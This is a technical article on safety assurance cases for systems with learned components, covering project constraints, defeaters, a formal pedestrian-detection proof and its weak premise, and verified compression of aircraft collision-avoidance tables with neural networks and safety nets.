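# Bounding learned components by project constraints in safety assurance cases

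## Assurance cases and the constraints a project can set

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system has a required property in a stated context. When the property is safety, engineers call it a safety case. The practice developed largely in British industry. Earlier law had accumulated specific rules, but the Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974 set general goals, and operators had to show how they met those goals. In 1988 a fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people, and Lord Cullen's report on the accident led to a requirement that offshore operators submit a safety case. Most regulated sectors in the United Kingdom now use safety cases, as Stroud recounts in *Assurance Cases Past, Present and Future* (2026).

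Traditional assurance cases rely on an explanation of how the system works. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, ask for a near-complete understanding of the system, its hazards, and how the design deals with them. Engineers lack that understanding of learned components, which are parts such as neural networks whose behaviour comes from training on data. A project can still use a learned component, usually by setting a project constraint, which limits where the component works, what it is for, or how much it controls. Engineers disagree about how much of the missing explanation such a constraint can replace.

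### A drone that must stay in its box

Suppose a survey company flies a small drone over farmland. The flight controller is a neural network that the company trained in simulation, and the drone must stay inside a fixed block of air, V, 400 metres square and 100 metres high. *Learning Safe-by-Design Neural Network Controllers* (2026) describes a similar set-up, in which networks learned to keep a simulated fixed-wing aircraft inside virtual fences. A much simplified assurance case for the drone might look like this.

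| Part of the case | Content | What supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Top claim | The drone stays inside V on every survey flight | The four claims below |
| Path subclaim | The controller always commands a path at least 7 m from the walls and ceiling of V | 10,000 simulated flights |
| Tracking subclaim | The drone's estimated position is never more than 4 m from the commanded path | Flight tests in wind |
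| Position subclaim | The estimated position is never more than 2 m from the true one | Comparison with surveyed ground markers |
| Side claim | All three distances use the same map coordinates and hold from take-off to landing | Configuration review, analysis of flight phases |
| Context | Daylight, wind up to 8 m/s, satellite positioning available, this version of the software | |

A claim is a statement that can be true or false. Evidence is something people have observed or measured, and an argument explains why the claims or evidence below a claim are reason to accept it. Context is part of the definition of an assurance case, so a claim that a system is safe applies only to a given context. The international standard on systems and software assurance, ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026, defines an assurance case as an argument for a claim "under a given context". The British defence standard 00-56,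 which Rushby quotes in *The Indefeasibility Criterion For Effective Assurance Cases*, refers to safety "for a given application in a given operating environment".

### Deductive and inductive steps

The step from the four supporting claims to the top claim is deductive, so if the supporting claims are true, the top claim must be true as well. The drone's true position is within 2 m of the estimate, and the estimate is within 4 m of the commanded path, so the drone is at most 6 m from the path. Because the path stays 7 m inside the boundary, the drone stays at least 1 m inside it.

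The side claim matters because if the company tested tracking only in level flight, the 4 m bound might fail during the climb, and the geometric argument would not hold there. If the company had instead divided the argument by hazard (gusts, motor failure, loss of the satellite signal), the side claim would have been that the list of hazards is complete and that the analysis also covers combinations of them.

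The path subclaim depends on an inductive step. In 10,000 simulated flights the controller never commanded a path closer than 7 m to the boundary, and the company wants to conclude from this that it never will. The evidence makes the conclusion more likely but does not guarantee it. Most published assurance cases contain many such steps, and *CoDefeater* (2024), a paper on finding weaknesses in assurance cases with language models, treats the inductive style as typical. This is somewhat awkward because, under the international standard, an argument is valid only when true premises imply a true conclusion.

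Assurance 2.0, a method developed by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, pushes practice towards the stricter reading. Its founding manifesto, *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020), called for reasoning that was as deductive as possible and inductive only where strictly necessary, with every remaining gap acknowledged. The later *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* is firmer. It argues that if subclaims merely "strongly suggest" the claim above them, then either the step is a fallacy or some subclaim is missing, and whatever is missing may be hiding a safety flaw. The premises need only be reasonable or plausible, as in any argument about the physical world, but the steps between them should have no gaps.

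Applied to the drone, the advice is to separate what the company measured from what it wants to believe. The measured claim concerns 10,000 simulated flights. To deduce a conclusion about all flights, the company needs a further claim, roughly that anything the controller could do wrong in the permitted conditions would have shown up in those simulations. That claim should alarm a reader. The argument still depends on induction, but the inductive step is now stated explicitly, so a reviewer can challenge it. For a learned component, it may be the weakest claim in the whole case.

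The measured claim also needs careful wording. The manifesto gives a similar example from nuclear practice, in which an analyst first claims that a system passed N tests. Nearly any system will eventually pass N tests if failures along the way don't count, so the analyst has to rewrite the claim as N successive demands without failure and no other failures.

Evidence also has to discriminate between a claim and its opposite. Among the measures of this that Bloomfield and Rushby discuss is one due to Kemeny and Oppenheim. With e for the evidence, c for the claim and ¬c for its negation, the weight of the evidence is

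[P(e | c) − P(e | ¬c)] / [P(e | c) + P(e | ¬c)]

A large number of tests can be worth very little as evidence. Suppose the company's simulator has no gusts. A controller that behaves badly only in gusts would then pass the simulations as easily as a sound one. If each had a 95 per cent chance of a clean record, the weight would be zero, however many flights the company ran. If adding realistic gusts cut the flawed controller's chance to 5 per cent, the weight would rise to 0.9. These figures are invented, and the manifesto mostly recommends informal judgements of low, medium and high rather than numbers.

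Besides adding rigour, deductive steps make confidence easy to calculate. When the supporting claims are independent, confidence in the claim above them is the product of the confidence in each. For the drone, four claims held at 95 per cent give about 81 per cent, which shows how confidence can fall in a long argument. Other ways of calculating confidence have done badly. Graydon and Holloway, whose work the manifesto cites, examined 12 probabilistic proposals and got implausible results from all of them.

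### Defeaters, and when to stop looking for them

A defeater is a stated reason why a claim, a piece of evidence or a reasoning step might be wrong. The manifesto distinguishes two kinds. An undercutting defeater is a reason to think the evidence does not adequately support the claim, such as the simulator's lack of gusts. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false, such as a flight log in which the drone commanded a path 3 m from the wall.

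Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024), in *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0*, set out what should happen next. As long as a defeater is open, the claim it points to counts as unsupported, and so does every claim that depends on it, up to the top. The developers may refute the defeater with an argument of its own, e.g. by showing that the simulator did include gusts after all. If the defeater turns out to be correct, they have to change the case, and perhaps the drone. Or they may accept the flaw as a residual doubt, provided they judge it insignificant and record why. (Some engineers prefer to build the whole case in this negative way, by listing the reasons why the top claim could be false and refuting each. The name for that is eliminative argumentation.)

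Project constraints can enter a case at this point. To answer the gust defeater, the company could build a better simulator. It could also lower the permitted wind from 8 m/s to 3 m/s, where gusts are too weak to matter. The objection would then no longer apply, even though the company had learned nothing new about the network. Bloomfield and colleagues also mention adding a monitor that detects the hazardous condition while the system runs and masks it.

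Assurance 2.0 takes its criterion for ending the search for defeaters from the theory of knowledge. An argument is indefeasible when its makers have considered all credible doubts so thoroughly that they are confident none remains that would change the decision. *The Indefeasibility Criterion for Assurance Cases* (Rushby, 2020) presents this as a substitute for knowing that a system is safe, which would take omniscience. Doubts may remain, as long as the people responsible know about them and have made a conscious decision on each. An argument is not indefeasible if there could be a doubt that nobody has thought of, or one that was identified but never dealt with.

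The standard is demanding and relies on judgement throughout. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applied the method to a case about the misuse of AI for cyberattacks and found a doubt about the evidence that might well have been significant. Assurance 2.0 gave no threshold for deciding whether it was, so the paper assumed the doubt was minor. Bloomfield and Rushby might fairly reply that no general method could set a threshold, because it depends on the system and the stakes. Still, two competent teams could apply the standard to the same drone and disagree about whether the case was finished.

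### The right requirement and the right implementation

Some defeaters concern the drone and others concern the box. Verification shows that an implementation meets its requirements, while validation shows that the requirements are right for the world. The drone might stay entirely within V even though V was drawn on an old map and includes a new public footpath. Or the map might be correct but the requirement too weak, because a drone can fall on a farm worker in the middle of the field without leaving V.

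Mathematics helps with only one of these tasks. *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* quotes Cliff Jones, who helped to create an early formal specification method at IBM's Vienna laboratory. Jones says that the most anyone can prove, even in theory, is that a program satisfies a formal specification, and that mathematics cannot show whether the specification does something useful. This applies to hand-written software as much as to neural networks.

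A constraint can make both verification and validation easier. A lower wind limit leaves less behaviour to verify and fewer situations in which the requirement could be the wrong one. But the wind limit is now a requirement too, and somebody has to validate it. If the company measures wind at ground level and the drone flies at 90 m, where the air usually moves faster, the figure in the context may be a poor guide to the wind the drone meets.

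### Four kinds of constraint

Projects most often begin with the operating conditions. Engineers who work on automated vehicles call the stated conditions in which a system or component is designed to work its operational design domain (ODD). The drone's ODD is daylight, wind up to 8 m/s and a working satellite signal. A shuttle bus that runs only on a dedicated track has a far narrower ODD than a car for city streets, so its designers have fewer conditions to cover in the assurance case.

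A project can also set scope limits, which restrict a system's function and users but not its physical surroundings. The company might allow the drone to take survey photographs but not make deliveries, and might let only trained staff launch it. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an office system that is safe when authorised employees use it with text-only input from internal data sources.

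A project can also restrict the component's authority over actuators, the motors and control surfaces that turn a command into movement. The drone's network might be allowed to request any speed up to 5 m/s but not to switch off the motors. In some designs the component has no direct authority. One example in the taxonomy of Lee and colleagues is a system that cannot send commands directly to industrial equipment, so a person or another program has to act on its output.

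The last kind of constraint concerns the architecture around the component. A designer can add a separate monitor, an independent source of position data, or a person who can take over. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control System* (2022) analyzes the hazards of a neural network that flies crewed test aircraft with several such layers around it. One layer monitors for collisions, another monitors for the edge of the permitted airspace, and a third switches control to a safety pilot when the aircraft breaks any of a set of limits, which define a flight envelope narrower than the aircraft's own. In that design, the limits on the network's authority are hard to separate from the surrounding architecture. For the drone, the corresponding part would be a guard that enforces the boundary of V.

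Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, think that most of the effort should go into the surrounding system. They borrow a contrast between "safe AI" and "safe use of AI", and complain that as more of a system consists of AI, attention shifts from the use to the AI itself, where they think credible assurance is hardest to get.

"Project constraint" is a descriptive label for all four kinds. Standards and official papers use other names, including some already mentioned, such as context, operating environment and operational design domain. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), written for the US Department of Defense, uses "defined scope" and puts it at the front of the top claim, which is that "while operating within its defined scope", each system is to achieve its intended outcomes without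 unacceptable risk.

### What a constraint does to the claim

That opening phrase weakens the claim from "the system is safe" to "if the constraints hold, the system is safe", which is easier to support. If the constraints don't hold, the conditional claim carries no information about whether the system is safe. For example, if a company permitted flight only in conditions that never occur, the claim would be true of any drone.

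Software engineers can express such claims as assume-guarantee contracts. *Modular Assurance of Complex Systems Using Contract-Based Design Principles* (McGeorge and Glomsrud, 2024) describes such a contract as a set of assumptions paired with a guarantee that the component delivers if the assumptions hold. Under this method, one team can show that the component meets its contract without knowing anything about the rest of the system. Someone else must then show that the assumptions are satisfied, either because another component guarantees them or because the same assumption about the outside world applies to the system as a whole.

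So the company with the drone must show that C holds. This duty is easy to overlook because C tends to appear in the context box or among the assumptions, and Assurance 2.0 counts a designated and justified assumption as true with no argument beneath it. How hard it is to show that C holds depends on the constraint. The company built the limit on the motors and can inspect it, but it can only measure or forecast the wind, and it relies on people to follow the rule about trained staff. Accordingly, where safety depends on context, Lee and colleagues expect evidence that something enforces the boundary. Where safety depends on what the system is unable to do, they expect an inspection of the mechanism or an attempt to defeat it.

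The company also has to show what happens when C stops holding. In the taxonomy of Lee and colleagues, a constrained claim leaves this open and only makes safety conditional on stated limits. For example, the drone stays inside V in wind up to 8 m/s. An envelope-constrained claim also covers what happens outside those limits. When the wind rises above 8 m/s, the system detects the change and brings the drone to a safe state, perhaps by landing it or handing over to a pilot.

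The addition is harder to support than it sounds. In wind of 8 m/s, the drone may already be 6 m off its commanded path, with 1 m of margin left. If stronger wind then carries it outward at 2 m/s, the system has half a second to detect the drift and respond. The company could widen the margin, but that would shrink the area the drone can survey. It would also need evidence of how the drone behaves in wind that the company itself has declared the drone was not designed for.

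Published work has focused more on the conditions under which a safety claim holds than on what happens when a system leaves them. Lee and colleagues reviewed 112 studies and found that conditional claims with empirical support were the most common form of AI safety case, while at most a tenth of the studies linked their claims to monitoring and governance once the system was in operation. The review covered papers, and industrial safety cases, which companies rarely publish, may be better.

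Engineers who agree on all of this can still disagree about what should support "if C, then S" when part of the system is learned. One view is that projects should narrow the task until they can deductively verify the learned component itself, i.e. prove that it meets a written specification for every input the specification covers. Another is that they should treat the component as untrusted and rest the case on a separate checker that overrides it when a check fails. The third is that they should declare a domain, gather evidence inside it, and argue from that evidence that the component's failures will not exceed a stated rate.

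## What proof leaves open in a learned component

A self-driving car has to find pedestrians in camera images, usually with a neural network. The network draws a rectangle, called a bounding box, around each person it detects, and the software that plans the car's path treats the space outside the boxes as free. In *Logically Sound Arguments for the Effectiveness of ML Safety Measures*, Cheng, Schuster and Burton (2021) identified the conditions needed to prove that the boxes always cover the pedestrians. Their short, computer-checked proof depends on a premise that no real car could satisfy.

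### Making the boxes bigger

Developers commonly score a predicted box by its intersection-over-union (IoU), the area where the predicted and true boxes overlap divided by the total area they cover. The score is 1 when the boxes coincide and 0 when they don't overlap. Cheng and colleagues point out that a box with a higher score can be more dangerous. Suppose a pedestrian fills an area 40 pixels wide and 100 high. A box over the left-hand 30 columns has an IoU of 0.75, but it leaves a quarter of the person in what the planner treats as empty road. A box twice as wide and twice as high, centred on the same person, has an IoU of 0.25, but a car that stays out of it cannot hit them.

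Cheng and colleagues count a detection as safe if the predicted box strictly contains the box that a human annotator drew. Networks often fail this test by a small margin. Instead of retraining the network, they add a post-processor, ordinary software that enlarges every box the network predicts.

The enlargement ratios come from the training data. For each predicted box that does not cover its label, the engineers measure how much the box would have to grow. In the paper's example, three boxes need to be 1.9, 1.8 and 1.0 times as wide and 1.0, 1.2 and 1.0 times as high. The engineers keep the largest ratio in each direction, so in operation every box becomes 1.9 times as wide and 1.2 times as high. (If the network misses a pedestrian altogether, there is no box to enlarge. The method deals only with people whom the network has detected but located imprecisely.)

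### The proof

Goal G1 is that the enlarged boxes cover the pedestrians throughout the operational design domain, and four premises support it. In the formulas, d is an image, DNN(d) is the network's prediction, label(d) is the annotator's box, and truth(d) is where the pedestrian really is.

| | In words | In logic |
|---|---|---|
| G1 | On every image in the ODD, the enlarged box covers the pedestrian | ∀d: ODD(d) → Cover(Enlarge(DNN(d)), truth(d)) |
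| E1 | Any behaviour that holds on all the training images also holds on all images in the ODD | ∀B, F₁, F₂: [∀d: Training(d) → B(F₁(DNN(d)), F₂(d))] → [∀d: ODD(d) → B(F₁(DNN(d)), F₂(d))] |
| E2 | On every training image, the enlarged box covers the label | ∀d: Training(d) → Cover(Enlarge(DNN(d)), label(d)) |
| E3 | On every training image, the label covers the pedestrian | ∀d: Training(d) → Cover(label(d), truth(d)) |
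| E4 | If X covers Y and Y covers Z, then X covers Z | ∀X, Y, Z: (Cover(X, Y) ∧ Cover(Y, Z)) → Cover(X, Z) |

The first version of the argument had only E1 and E2, which together do not imply G1. E2 says that the enlarged boxes work on the training data, and E1 says that the training data represent the ODD faithfully. An ODD could consist of a single image that is also the whole training set. E1 is then trivially true, because there are no further images for the behaviour to carry over to. If the annotator drew the label too tightly and cut off the pedestrian's outstretched arm, the enlarged box can cover the label, making E2 true, and still stop short of the hand. G1 is then false, because it is about the pedestrian and not the label.

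E3 supplies the missing connection. E4 is obvious if you picture three nested rectangles, but someone has to state it because a theorem prover treats "Cover" as a symbol with no built-in meaning.

With all four premises, the proof goes through. On any training image, the enlarged box covers the label (E2) and the label covers the pedestrian (E3), so the enlarged box covers the pedestrian (E4). Cheng and colleagues call this intermediate result E5:

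∀d: Training(d) → Cover(Enlarge(DNN(d)), truth(d))

E1 applies to any behaviour B and any functions F₁ and F₂. If B is Cover, F₁ is Enlarge and F₂ is truth, the first half of E1 becomes E5 and the second half becomes G1. Since E5 is true, G1 follows. The team checked the derivation in PVS, an interactive theorem prover that Rushby helped to develop.

The exercise was worth doing for E3 alone, because an annotation team can audit its labels only if someone has noticed that the safety argument depends on them. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (Murugesan, Wong and colleagues, 2024) has since introduced a tool that automates part of this work by turning the claims in an assurance case into logical rules and searching them for gaps and contradictions. Such a tool might well have caught the absence of E3, but it could not have established whether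 E1 is true.

### The premise about unseen images

Cheng and colleagues call E1 "extremely strong" and adopt it to keep the example simple. Taken literally, E1 is true only if the training set already contains every image in the ODD. Suppose one is missing. F₂ can be any function from images to boxes, so it could return box P for every training image and a different box, Q, for the missing image. Let B be the behaviour "the second box is P". B holds on all the training images but fails on the missing one, which makes E1 false.

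E1 could be repaired by assuming only the part that the proof uses, which is that if the enlarged boxes cover the pedestrians in training, they also cover them in the ODD. This weaker premise could be true of a real car. But once the engineers have established E5, it is true exactly when G1 is true, so assuming it is very close to assuming the conclusion. The proof lets a reviewer see the difficulty in one place but does not reduce it.

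A single image is enough to break the argument. Suppose that in operation a pedestrian occupies columns 100 to 175 of an image, and the network predicts a box of the right height that spans only columns 100 to 150. The box is centred on column 125, so to reach column 175 without moving its centre, its half-width must grow from 25 columns to 50, a factor of 2.0. The post-processor applies a factor of 1.9, so the enlarged box ends at column 172.5 and doesn't cover the last two and a half columns of the pedestrian.

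G1 is now false, because it covers every image in the ODD. E1 is false too, even in its weaker form, because the enlarged boxes did cover everyone in the training data. E2 is still true because the training images have not changed, and E3 and E4 are also still true. The computer-checked proof remains valid, because it establishes that the premises imply the goal, and one of the premises is false.

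### A stronger theorem with a new premise

In the counterexample the measured ratio was too small, and a natural response is to calculate the worst case instead of measuring it. Schuster, Seferis and colleagues (2022), in *Unaligned but Safe*, did this in a follow-up from the same institute. If the IoU between the predicted box and the true one is never less than α, then the ratio

k = (2 − α) / α

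is always large enough to cover the pedestrian, and no smaller ratio works in every case.

The overlap between the predicted and true boxes makes up at least a fraction α of the true box, so the true box is at most 1/α times as wide as the overlap. In the worst case, the predicted box sits flush with one edge of the true box, and all the missing width is on the other side. The predicted box grows equally in both directions, so only half of the growth helps cover the missing width. The pedestrian at columns 100 to 175 is an example of this worst case. The IoU is 50/75, or 2/3, and the formula gives 2.0.

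Schuster and colleagues note that the earlier guarantee depended on the training data generalising and that the new derivation does not. This is true of the formula, but to use it, a project has to claim that the IoU will stay above α on future images, and it has to support that claim with images it already has. With α at 0.5 the ratio is 3, so each box covers nine times its original area, and a car that gives pedestrians that much room may be unable to get down a narrow street. With α at 0.9 the ratio falls to about 1.22, but the project then has to defend a much stronger claim about the network.

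Part of the enlargement can come from the planner, which normally leaves some space around obstacles. If the predicted box corresponds to a width of W metres and the planner adds X metres on each side, the buffer adds 2X/W to the ratio. In the counterexample the shortfall was 0.1, so if the predicted box represents 40 cm, a buffer of 2 cm on each side would have been enough. But a fixed buffer helps less as objects get wider, so Schuster and colleagues have to assume a maximum width for each type of object, which a pedestrian carrying a ladder, for example, might exceed.

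### Why a confidence score cannot fill the gap

Some engineers would rather assign a number to each premise and combine the numbers than argue about whether E1 is strictly true. One family of methods uses Dempster-Shafer theory, which provides mathematical rules for combining degrees of belief based on evidence. Cheng and colleagues consider applying such a rule to the first version of their argument. If someone has complete confidence in E1 and E2, the rule may give complete confidence in G1, although G1 does not follow without E3. They conclude that the combined score is only an upper bound on the support the argument gives. The actual support could be far lower, depending on unstated premises.

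Simple multiplication has the same defect. Suppose a team gives E1 a confidence of 0.9, E2 0.95, E3 0.8 and E4 1. The product is about 0.68. If the team forgets E3, the product rises to about 0.86, so the broken argument gets the better score. Bloomfield and Rushby observe that cutting any branch out of an argument increases the product at the top. They recommend checking the logic first and calculating confidence only for arguments that pass.

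Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, no longer recommend multiplying confidence in the subclaims as a general method, because this does not reflect why a claim has several subclaims. If testing and static analysis (examining code without running it) both support the same claim, the second should add to the reader's confidence, but multiplying reduces it. Multiplying is still suitable where every premise is necessary, as in the pedestrian argument, provided the team judges each premise assuming the others hold.

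The harder problem is justifying the 0.9 for E1. Bloomfield and Rushby remark that the conditions that make a reasoning step legitimate are often the main source of residual doubt, and E1 is such a condition. A team could assign the same 0.9 after carefully studying its training data or because nobody could think of an objection. Statistical evidence can replace the guess with something better, but it supports a limit on the failure rate, not the universal claim in E1.

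### The specification, the data and the world

Very little of this is peculiar to bounding boxes. Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, writes the requirement on a learned system M as an assume-guarantee contract, with A for the assumptions about an input i and G for the guarantee about the output:

∀i: A(i) → G(i, M(i))

Burton considers it impossible in practice to prove this for all inputs, so engineers have to infer it from evidence. The guarantee, the inputs and the assumptions each present a difficulty.

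The guarantee needs a specification. For all but the most trivial tasks, nobody can list the correct output for every input, which is why developers use training data. Burton's example is the requirement "detect a pedestrian in the road." It doesn't define what makes someone a pedestrian, such as whether a child on a scooter counts, or a person bending over to tie a shoelace behind a parked car. It also doesn't specify how far away the car must detect pedestrians, how much of a person may be hidden, or how many misses in a row the car can tolerate.

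A project can settle such questions in words, but the network receives only pixel values. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (Burton and Herd, 2023) describes a pedestrian as an emergent phenomenon from the point of view of the pixels, meaning that the concept exists at a different level from the parts of the image and is hard to derive from them. In the proof of G1, the function truth(d) looks like the others, and PVS accepted it as a symbol with no definition, but nobody knows how to write that definition. Neural network verifiers can prove some properties of a network for whole ranges of inputs, but only if someone has written the property in terms of those inputs and the network's outputs.

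Burton and Herd use the term "semantic gap" for the difference between what people intend a system to do and what its specification states. They attribute the gap to the complexity of the system and its surroundings, and to the transfer of decisions from people to machines. An instruction to watch out for pedestrians can be vague when given to a human driver, who already knows roughly what it involves.

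No proof shows that a set of images represents a domain. Burton relaxes the contract to accept some failures, as long as the guarantee holds with a high enough probability for inputs that satisfy the assumptions. That probability depends on how often each kind of input occurs in the ODD, which nobody knows exactly for something as complicated as driving. As an invented example, suppose a network fails on 1 in 1,000 images taken in dry daylight and on 1 in 50 taken on wet nights. If wet nights make up 2 per cent of the test images, the measured failure rate is about 1.4 in 1,000. On a route where they make up 20 per cent, the same network fails on 4.8 in 1,000. Even if the test measured the failure rate for each condition accurately, its overall rate would be wrong for that route because the mix of images is different.

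The proof assumes ODD(d), which is true of any image that the project's description of the domain admits, so the proof applies to those images. Whether the car will meet only such images depends on streets and weather. For instance, a description that lists rain, darkness and fog may leave out low sun on a wet road, and the omission would not create a contradiction in the logic. The drone's outdated map illustrated the same validation problem, but that map covered one field and this description has to cover a city.

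### Uncertainty about the argument itself

Burton and Herd distinguish uncertainty in the environment, in sensors' observations of it, and in the technical system. They add assurance uncertainty, which is a lack of knowledge about whether the assurance argument is complete and valid. It can affect the argument's context, evidence, or inferences.

This helps explain why more testing sometimes achieves little. In the pedestrian argument, doubts about the labels are doubts about evidence, and a better audit would reduce them. E1 is an inference. The meanings of "pedestrian" and "ODD" are part of the context. A team that responds to a doubt about context by running another million test images will measure performance more precisely, but may still be using the wrong definitions.

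Burton and Herd also borrow Frank Knight's 1921 distinction between decisions under risk, where people know the probabilities, and decisions under uncertainty, where they do not. Certainty is rarely available in safety work, so on this account the goal of an assurance case should be to allow decisions under risk. E1 is awkward because a team may be unable to tell whether it faces risk or uncertainty.

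A convincing safety case may still be possible for some learned components. Burton and Herd cite an earlier project in which Burton and others built a case that they regard as convincing, for a simple function with a simple learning method. The team could determine the relevant properties of the model and its environment with high certainty. For camera-based obstacle detection in automated vehicles, Burton and Herd report significant debate about whether anyone can make a convincing argument at all.

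As recently as 2025, *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy* (Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti), a paper for the 2026 Safety-Critical Systems Symposium, described gaps that engineers must still close before autonomous AI-based systems reach integrity comparable to that of conventional safety-critical systems. Burton has published on such assurance arguments since at least 2017, yet the paper claims only that its proposed extensions to conventional assurance, in combination, "may go some way to reducing" those gaps.

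### Which doubts can stay in the case

A project has to decide which of these doubts it can accept as residual. Bloomfield and Rushby judge a residual doubt by its risk, which combines the likelihood that the team was wrong to set it aside with the worst consequence of that mistake. They compare the risk with a threshold and use four categories.

A doubt is significant if its risk alone exceeds the threshold. It is minor if its risk falls below the threshold but many such doubts could together exceed it. For example, a static analysis may leave some questions for people to settle by hand, and 10 such questions might be acceptable while 100 would not be. A class of minor doubts is manageable if its number and combined severity stay below the threshold. Doubts are negligible if even a large number of them would not matter, as with warnings about programming style. A finished case may contain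 negligible doubts and manageable minor ones, but the team has to eliminate or mitigate any significant doubts.

Bloomfield and Rushby do not apply the categories to pedestrian detection, and doing so requires judgement. For a car driving at city speeds on public roads, the categories might apply as follows.

| Doubt | Category | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| PVS has accepted a faulty proof | Negligible | The proof is short enough to check by hand |
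| Some labels cut off part of a pedestrian (E3) | Minor, and manageable if an audit finds few | Each error is usually small, and a team can estimate how many there are |
| "Pedestrian" has no complete specification | Significant | The car might fail repeatedly to detect a whole group, such as wheelchair users |
| The training data may not represent the ODD (E1) | Significant | One unfamiliar scene could lead to a death |
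| The description of the ODD may not match the world | Significant | Evidence gathered inside the ODD says little about conditions its authors overlooked |

The third row is the most debatable. A careful definition that covers wheelchair users, children and people on scooters would leave mostly borderline cases, and those might be minor. Careful drafting is less likely to change the next two rows. Bloomfield and Rushby allow a residual doubt to stand for a missing subcase in an inductive step, so a team could formally record E1 as one. The team would still have to show that the risk was below the threshold, which looks very difficult on a city street.

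A project constraint can narrow the category a detector must recognise while leaving its network unchanged. For example, the same detector could be used in a shuttle that moves at walking pace along a fenced track, where the only people on foot are staff in high-visibility jackets. Someone could then nearly write down a definition of "pedestrian", and a team could photograph most of the range of scenes. At 5 km/h, the shuttle can stop within about half a metre of starting to brake. E1 is still unproved and, strictly, still false, but the doubt about it may now be minor as long as the fence is maintained.

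Engineers who hold any of the three views can accept all of this, including the point that a proof about a learned component is only as reliable as its premises about the world. They disagree about how to handle a significant doubt that they cannot eliminate. A project can look for a task whose guarantee contains nothing like truth(d), add a guard so that nobody is hurt if E1 is false, or replace the universal claim with a limit on the failure rate.

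## The case for proving more by narrowing the task

The weak point of the pedestrian proof was E1, its premise about images outside the training data. Some tasks avoid that problem because they have a finite list of inputs and a recorded correct output for each. A project can check a neural network for such a task against its complete specification, which removes doubts about labels and unseen images. Engineers who want to rely on proof therefore advise projects to look for such tasks, or to narrow a larger task until it becomes one.

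### A table that is also the specification

The main example is aircraft collision avoidance. Large airliners carry a system called TCAS, which warns pilots about nearby traffic and tells them to climb or descend. Its planned successor, ACAS X, includes a version for uncrewed aircraft, ACAS Xu, which can also advise a turn.

To work out the horizontal advisories, engineers described an encounter by seven quantities: the distance to the other aircraft, its bearing, its relative heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. They divided the range of each quantity into steps. For every combination, they calculated in advance the expected penalty for each of five possible advisories ("clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to the left or right). In flight, the system looks up the current combination and issues the advisory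 with the lowest penalty.

The result is a very large table. Boniol, Brunel and colleagues count nearly 90 million states for each of the five previous advisories, stored in five tables of 944 MB each (*Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, 2026). A current flight management computer has 512 MB of memory, less than one of these tables takes up, according to figures from Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (*On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, 2026).

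Neural networks can approximate the table in far less space. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) describes an array of 45 small networks that together need less than 3 MB. These networks only have to compress decisions that engineers have already made. For collision avoidance, the function truth(d) is a lookup in the table, whereas nobody could write down that function for pedestrians.

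### Proving selected properties

Reluplex was an early attempt to prove properties of these networks. Each network has 300 internal ReLU nodes, which pass on positive values unchanged and turn negative values into zero. Each node has two possible states, so a proof that checked every combination would have to cover 2³⁰⁰ cases. Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for solving linear inequalities. It allows node values to violate the ReLU rule temporarily during the search, and it splits the problem into cases only when necessary.

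The user states a property, and Reluplex searches for an input that violates it. If it proves that none exists, the property holds throughout a continuous region of inputs, including the gaps between the table's steps.

Katz and colleagues tried to verify ten properties. For 42 of the networks, they proved that the advisory is never "clear of conflict" in certain encounters with an intruder directly ahead. Proving another property for 41 networks took about four and a half days of computing, and Reluplex timed out on the other four. A third property was false, and the counterexample was an input on which the network disagreed with the table.

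These networks were about ten times larger than any that earlier tools had verified. But the results only partly support an assurance case, because checking ten properties leaves most of a network's behaviour unexamined. Reluplex also used floating-point arithmetic, which rounds numbers, so Katz and colleagues acknowledged that they could not guarantee its soundness.

### How a safety net works

A safety net replaces the selected properties with the single requirement that the system give the same advisory as the table in every listed state. In August 2026, Christensen and colleagues published safety nets for HCAS and VCAS, two simplified open-source systems based on early ACAS X prototypes. HCAS advises turns, and VCAS advises climbs and descents.

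The developers start with a trained network. A program goes through every state in the table, runs the network on it, and compares the network's advisory with the table's. Whenever the two differ, the program saves the state and the table's advisory in a separate store. In flight, the system rounds its sensor readings to the nearest listed state and looks for that state in the store. If the state is there, the system issues the saved advisory; otherwise, it runs the network.

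The proof has two cases. If a state is in the store, the system returns the table's advisory, which the program saved there. Otherwise, it returns the network's advisory, which matched the table's when the program checked it. The proof therefore doesn't rely on the network generalising to states the program didn't check. It does assume that the network gives the same outputs on the aircraft as it did in the check. A different processor might round differently and reverse a near-tie between two advisories, so a project would be wise to repeat the comparison on the flight hardware.

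The quality of the network affects only the size of the store. The system would be just as correct with a useless network that always gave "clear of conflict", but the store would have to hold every state that calls for a manoeuvre.

This also changes how developers train the network. They normally hold back some data for testing, to check that the network has not simply memorised its examples. Here memorising is the goal, so Christensen and colleagues train and test the network on the whole table.

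| | HCAS (turns) | VCAS (climbs and descents) |
|---|---|---|
| Number of networks | 40 | 9 |
| Listed states, all networks together | 2.2 million | 36.5 million |
| States on which the network matches the table, on average | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the store | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Total size | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

The store makes up nearly all of the vertical system, because it holds 2.23 per cent of 36.5 million states, or more than 800,000 entries. Both systems would fit in the memory of current aircraft computers. On the workstation used for training, each produced an advisory in less than a tenth of a millisecond, and ACAS X needs only one per second.

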